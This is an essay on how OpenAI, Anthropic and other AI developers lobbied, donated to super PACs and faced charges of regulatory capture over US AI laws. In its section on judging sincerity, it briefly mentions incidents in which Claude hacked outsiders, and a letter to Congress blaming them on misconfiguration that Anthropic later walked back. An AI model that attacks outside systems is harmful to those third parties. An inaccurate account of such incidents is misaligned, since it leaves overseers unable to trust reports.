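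OpenAI's conduct around SB 53 was more aggressive than a request for harmonized rules. While the bill was before the legislature, the company served Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that supported the bill, with a subpoena that asked for, among other things, communications about SB 53. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was backing Encode, which had supported his side in court. That could explain questions about funding, but it does not explain well why OpenAI asked about a state bill.

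OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not by itself a high-risk system, according to documents that Time magazine published the following year. Legislators were then considering whether to put general-purpose models in the high-risk category, which carried heavier duties. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the risk depends partly on what people use a model for, but the company was making it privately while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

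Anthropic's record is closer to its proposals, with exceptions. Amodei says the company helped pass laws including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On SB 1047, it asked California to drop a planned agency and to limit the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred. The legislature accepted several of its changes, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having, but did not ask him to sign it. Musk, who runs a rival developer, endorsed the bill outright.

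Jack Clark also complained in June 2025 that the RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations, although the bill then covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. Anthropic supported the law after New York revised it.

The leaked federal bill is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. In its June framework, Anthropic accepted preemption of state laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. thezvi thinks the draft fell well short of that, and that a weak text shared as late as September could become the starting point for negotiations. Cimino replied that the draft preserved state laws on liability, whistleblowers and child protection, and that Anthropic would clarify the states' role in setting standards for evaluators. Outsiders could criticize the draft only because someone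 gave it to the press. A company that wants outsiders to check its drafts could publish them when it sends them to Congress.

The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI politics and business, lists Google and Meta alongside OpenAI as strong opponents of SB 1047. Meta later refused to sign the European code. Neither Google nor Meta had asked for rules as strict as those Anthropic asked for, so their opposition was more consistent with their public positions, though it did no more for safety.

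### Lobbying budgets

According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000, $720,000 and slightly more than $3 million in the same three years. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

These spending totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for, such as whether they supported or opposed mandatory audits. The federal figures also leave out advertising, most work by trade associations, and lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, where most of the laws in the table were decided.

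### Who paid for the election campaigns?

The largest sums went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks dominated the debate over AI regulation in 2026: Leading the Future, which favors light federal rules, and Public First, which favors stricter ones. News reports often call them the OpenAI and Anthropic super PACs, which confuses a company's money with its executives' money.

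| Donor | Gave as | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | $40 million | Public First Action, a nonprofit, for education and policy work |
| Dario Amodei | Executive | $1 million | Public First's super PAC |
| Other Anthropic employees | Individuals | About $1.2 million or $2.15 million | Public First's super PAC |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna | Individuals | $50 million | Leading the Future and Republican campaigns |
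| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI | Investors | $116 million | Mainly Republicans |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Executive | Over $445 million | Mainly Republicans |

The totals for the Brockmans and the two investors come from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and Musk's comes from The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Musk's giving covered far more than AI policy, so it reveals little about what xAI wants. Reports disagree on how much Anthropic's employees gave. InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports a combined total of just over $2.2 million from Amodei and five employees. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports $2.15 million from employees in addition to Amodei's $1 million, but may be counting his gift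 twice.

The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to put $65 million of company money directly into state elections to support politicians friendly to the AI industry.

Anthropic barred Public First Action from using its gifts to influence elections. Anthropic (2026) stated this restriction clearly when it announced the second $20 million in July. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that neither the company nor the group disclosed the restriction on the first gift, announced in February, until a reporter asked in April. Many news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for campaigns, which probably made Public First look more formidable to politicians.

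Anthropic's restriction of its donation to education limits the group's election spending less than it seems to. US tax rules are usually understood to require such a nonprofit to spend less than half of its money on campaigns for or against candidates. Each dollar Anthropic reserves for education therefore lets the group spend almost another dollar from other donors on elections.

Still, other people paid for most of Public First's campaigning. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that the group says it put more than $63 million into the midterms. Even on the higher estimate, Amodei and his employees gave $3.15 million, or 5 percent of that.

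Leading the Future was less open about some of its money. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

OpenAI's proposals conflict most sharply with the political donations of its president, Greg Brockman, in the case of Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. In June 2026 OpenAI named that law as one of three that Congress should build on. The same month, Leading the Future, to which Brockman had given $25 million, helped defeat Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress. OpenAI can fairly say that Brockman gave his own money and that donors don't choose every race. But Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target in November 2025, and Brockman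 still planned to give it another $25 million. He backed out only after OpenAI employees protested about the race.

### What did the money buy?

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, bringing the two networks' total to about $117 million. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit compiled the results. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won.

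These win rates are weak evidence of influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC improves its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also mostly avoided close contests. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

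Bores lost his race even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican senator who lost a safe seat. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

Legislators who never face a campaign themselves may still avoid the subject after seeing what happened to Bores. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, thinks members of Congress will now be more afraid of voters than of AI money. But opponents of regulation need only 41 senators to block an AI law, since passing one takes 60 votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election.

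Anthropic's $40 million is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for the company. At its October revenue of $81 billion a year, it earns that much in about four hours:

$81 billion ÷ 365 days ≈ $222 million a day

$40 million ÷ $222 million ≈ 0.18 days

The gift is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than the headlines suggested. The political damage may be greater, since the gift could further strain relations with a White House that opposes its agenda.

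### Two charges against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging startups. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made similar arguments.

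Amodei replied in a public statement, covered in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He said that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would hurt the company, and that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The exemption is the stronger point, because a startup can be both a customer and a competitor. Companies below the threshold would also mostly avoid the extra cost of complying with a different law in every state, which Sacks could raise in response. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, with his own interest in light rules for startups.

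*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organized, made the opposite charge on November 18, 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns about, and alleges that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the leaders of groups that want to pause AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to accelerate it.

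Verdon and the pause campaigners can all sign a complaint about "self-serving regulation" because the phrase could mean rules that are too strict or too weak. The Center for AI Safety is more specific, alleging that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 support the allegation about California, and Clark's public criticism of the RAISE Act gives some support to the one about New York. The same record counts against Sacks's accusation, because a company trying to burden its rivals would have little reason to ask for a weaker law.

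The charge about safety pledges is accurate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. In a filing for investors, it also described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next. Anthropic's shareholders may therefore profit from the process Amodei wants to slow down. This doesn't prove that his warnings are insincere, because companies have to tell investors about their advantages.

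The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not immediately comment. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026) reports that in September the company had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" in response to a researcher who had resigned in protest. Having better safeguards than competitors would not address the signatories' concern that the whole industry is racing.

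The critics also have political and industry ties. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the center's director has advised xAI, and one of the signatories co-founded xAI. Dismissing every argument from someone with a financial interest would mean ignoring much of what both sides say.

### Are the warnings hype?

Critics also accuse companies of warning of catastrophe to make their products sound powerful. Gary Marcus said that talk of a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", according to The Star.

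In late 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter tested a version of this claim, that warnings of human extinction help sell AI, by collecting what the leaders of the biggest technology companies had said about the risk. If the warnings did help, most of these leaders should have been repeating them, because their companies were all benefiting from the boom. Only Elon Musk called AI an existential risk. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AI as capable as humans, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven.

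Altman warned of extinction in 2015 but had largely stopped by 2024, when OpenAI was much larger. According to the newsletter, fear of regulation, among other pressures, made executives more cautious about what they said. A more cynical explanation, from a reader commenting on the article, also fits the dates. The reader thought Altman stressed the danger while it helped him raise money and played it down once safety became expensive.

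Anthropic kept warning about the risks of AI in 2026. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count of the words published that year by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 of OpenAI's. That June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics said the company's own warnings had helped bring this about.

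Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) gives a more immediate cause, a dispute with the White House over how serious a security flaw was. The restrictions took the models offline for nearly three weeks. If Anthropic had been issuing warnings only to attract customers, it would have had a good reason to stop. Instead, Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares two months later, so the warnings can't have frightened many of them away.

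### How could anyone tell self-serving advice from profitable advice?

Advice can be right even when the company giving it profits from it. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling liquor on Sundays. The Baptists disapproved of drinking, and the bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed. The bootleggers' profits gave legislators a reason to check the law's details but didn't prove the Baptists wrong.

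A frontier developer may be in both positions at once. Its advice is objectionably self-serving if the company would still give it when it harmed the public. Nobody can directly observe whether the company would do so, and most of what a company does fits more than one motive.

thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Calvin and Amodei ran into this problem while arguing about Anthropic's character. Calvin's list of troubling acts included the leaked bill, the abandoned pause commitment, and a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked that letter back. Amodei answered with a list of acts that had required some sacrifice from the company, such as supporting SB 53, delaying a powerful model, and clashing with the Department of War. He acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior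 motive for each.

A company's actions are better evidence of sincerity when they serve the public against the company's own interest. Amodei's list includes support for controls on exporting chips, which may be good for national security but also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The list also includes refusing to sell to companies based in China, which is better evidence than supporting export controls because it directly gives up revenue.

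Legislators can also look at which options a developer supports within a rule. Requiring an outside evaluator could protect the public equally well whether the developer picks the evaluator or the government assigns one at random. A developer that wants an honest review should accept random assignment, so opposing it would suggest that the developer mainly wants the appearance of a review. Anthropic lists random assignment as an option, so Congress could ask the company to support making it a requirement.

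The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a demanding standard for anyone who alleges regulatory capture. The accuser should explain what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry acted to cause this shift. Salvaggio's charge about SB 1047 meets much of this standard, since OpenAI lobbied for a veto and got one, but people with no stake in OpenAI also thought the bill was a mistake. Sacks showed that Anthropic had supported state laws, but not that these laws gave it an advantage over startups.

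Now that Anthropic is a public company, its share price offers another way to test whom its proposals serve. In 1982 Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick used textile companies' share prices to argue that US limits on cotton dust had benefited some of the companies subject to them, though later researchers disputed the result. Economists could check how Anthropic's shares move when a bill it supports unexpectedly advances or stalls. A rise when the bill advances would not prove capture, because investors might also expect the law to prevent a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. If the shares fell instead, that would be fairly good evidence that Anthropic was asking for something costly to itself.

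A company is easier to judge fairly if its critics say in advance what would change their minds. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast developers' models improve, which could weaken the advantage that Anthropic described to investors. If Anthropic spent a substantial sum campaigning for the bill, critics would find it harder to call its support for regulation a sales strategy, although the limit could also protect Anthropic's lead. OpenAI could face a similar test if a member of Congress introduced a bill that set a rate for the higher corporate tax OpenAI favored in April.
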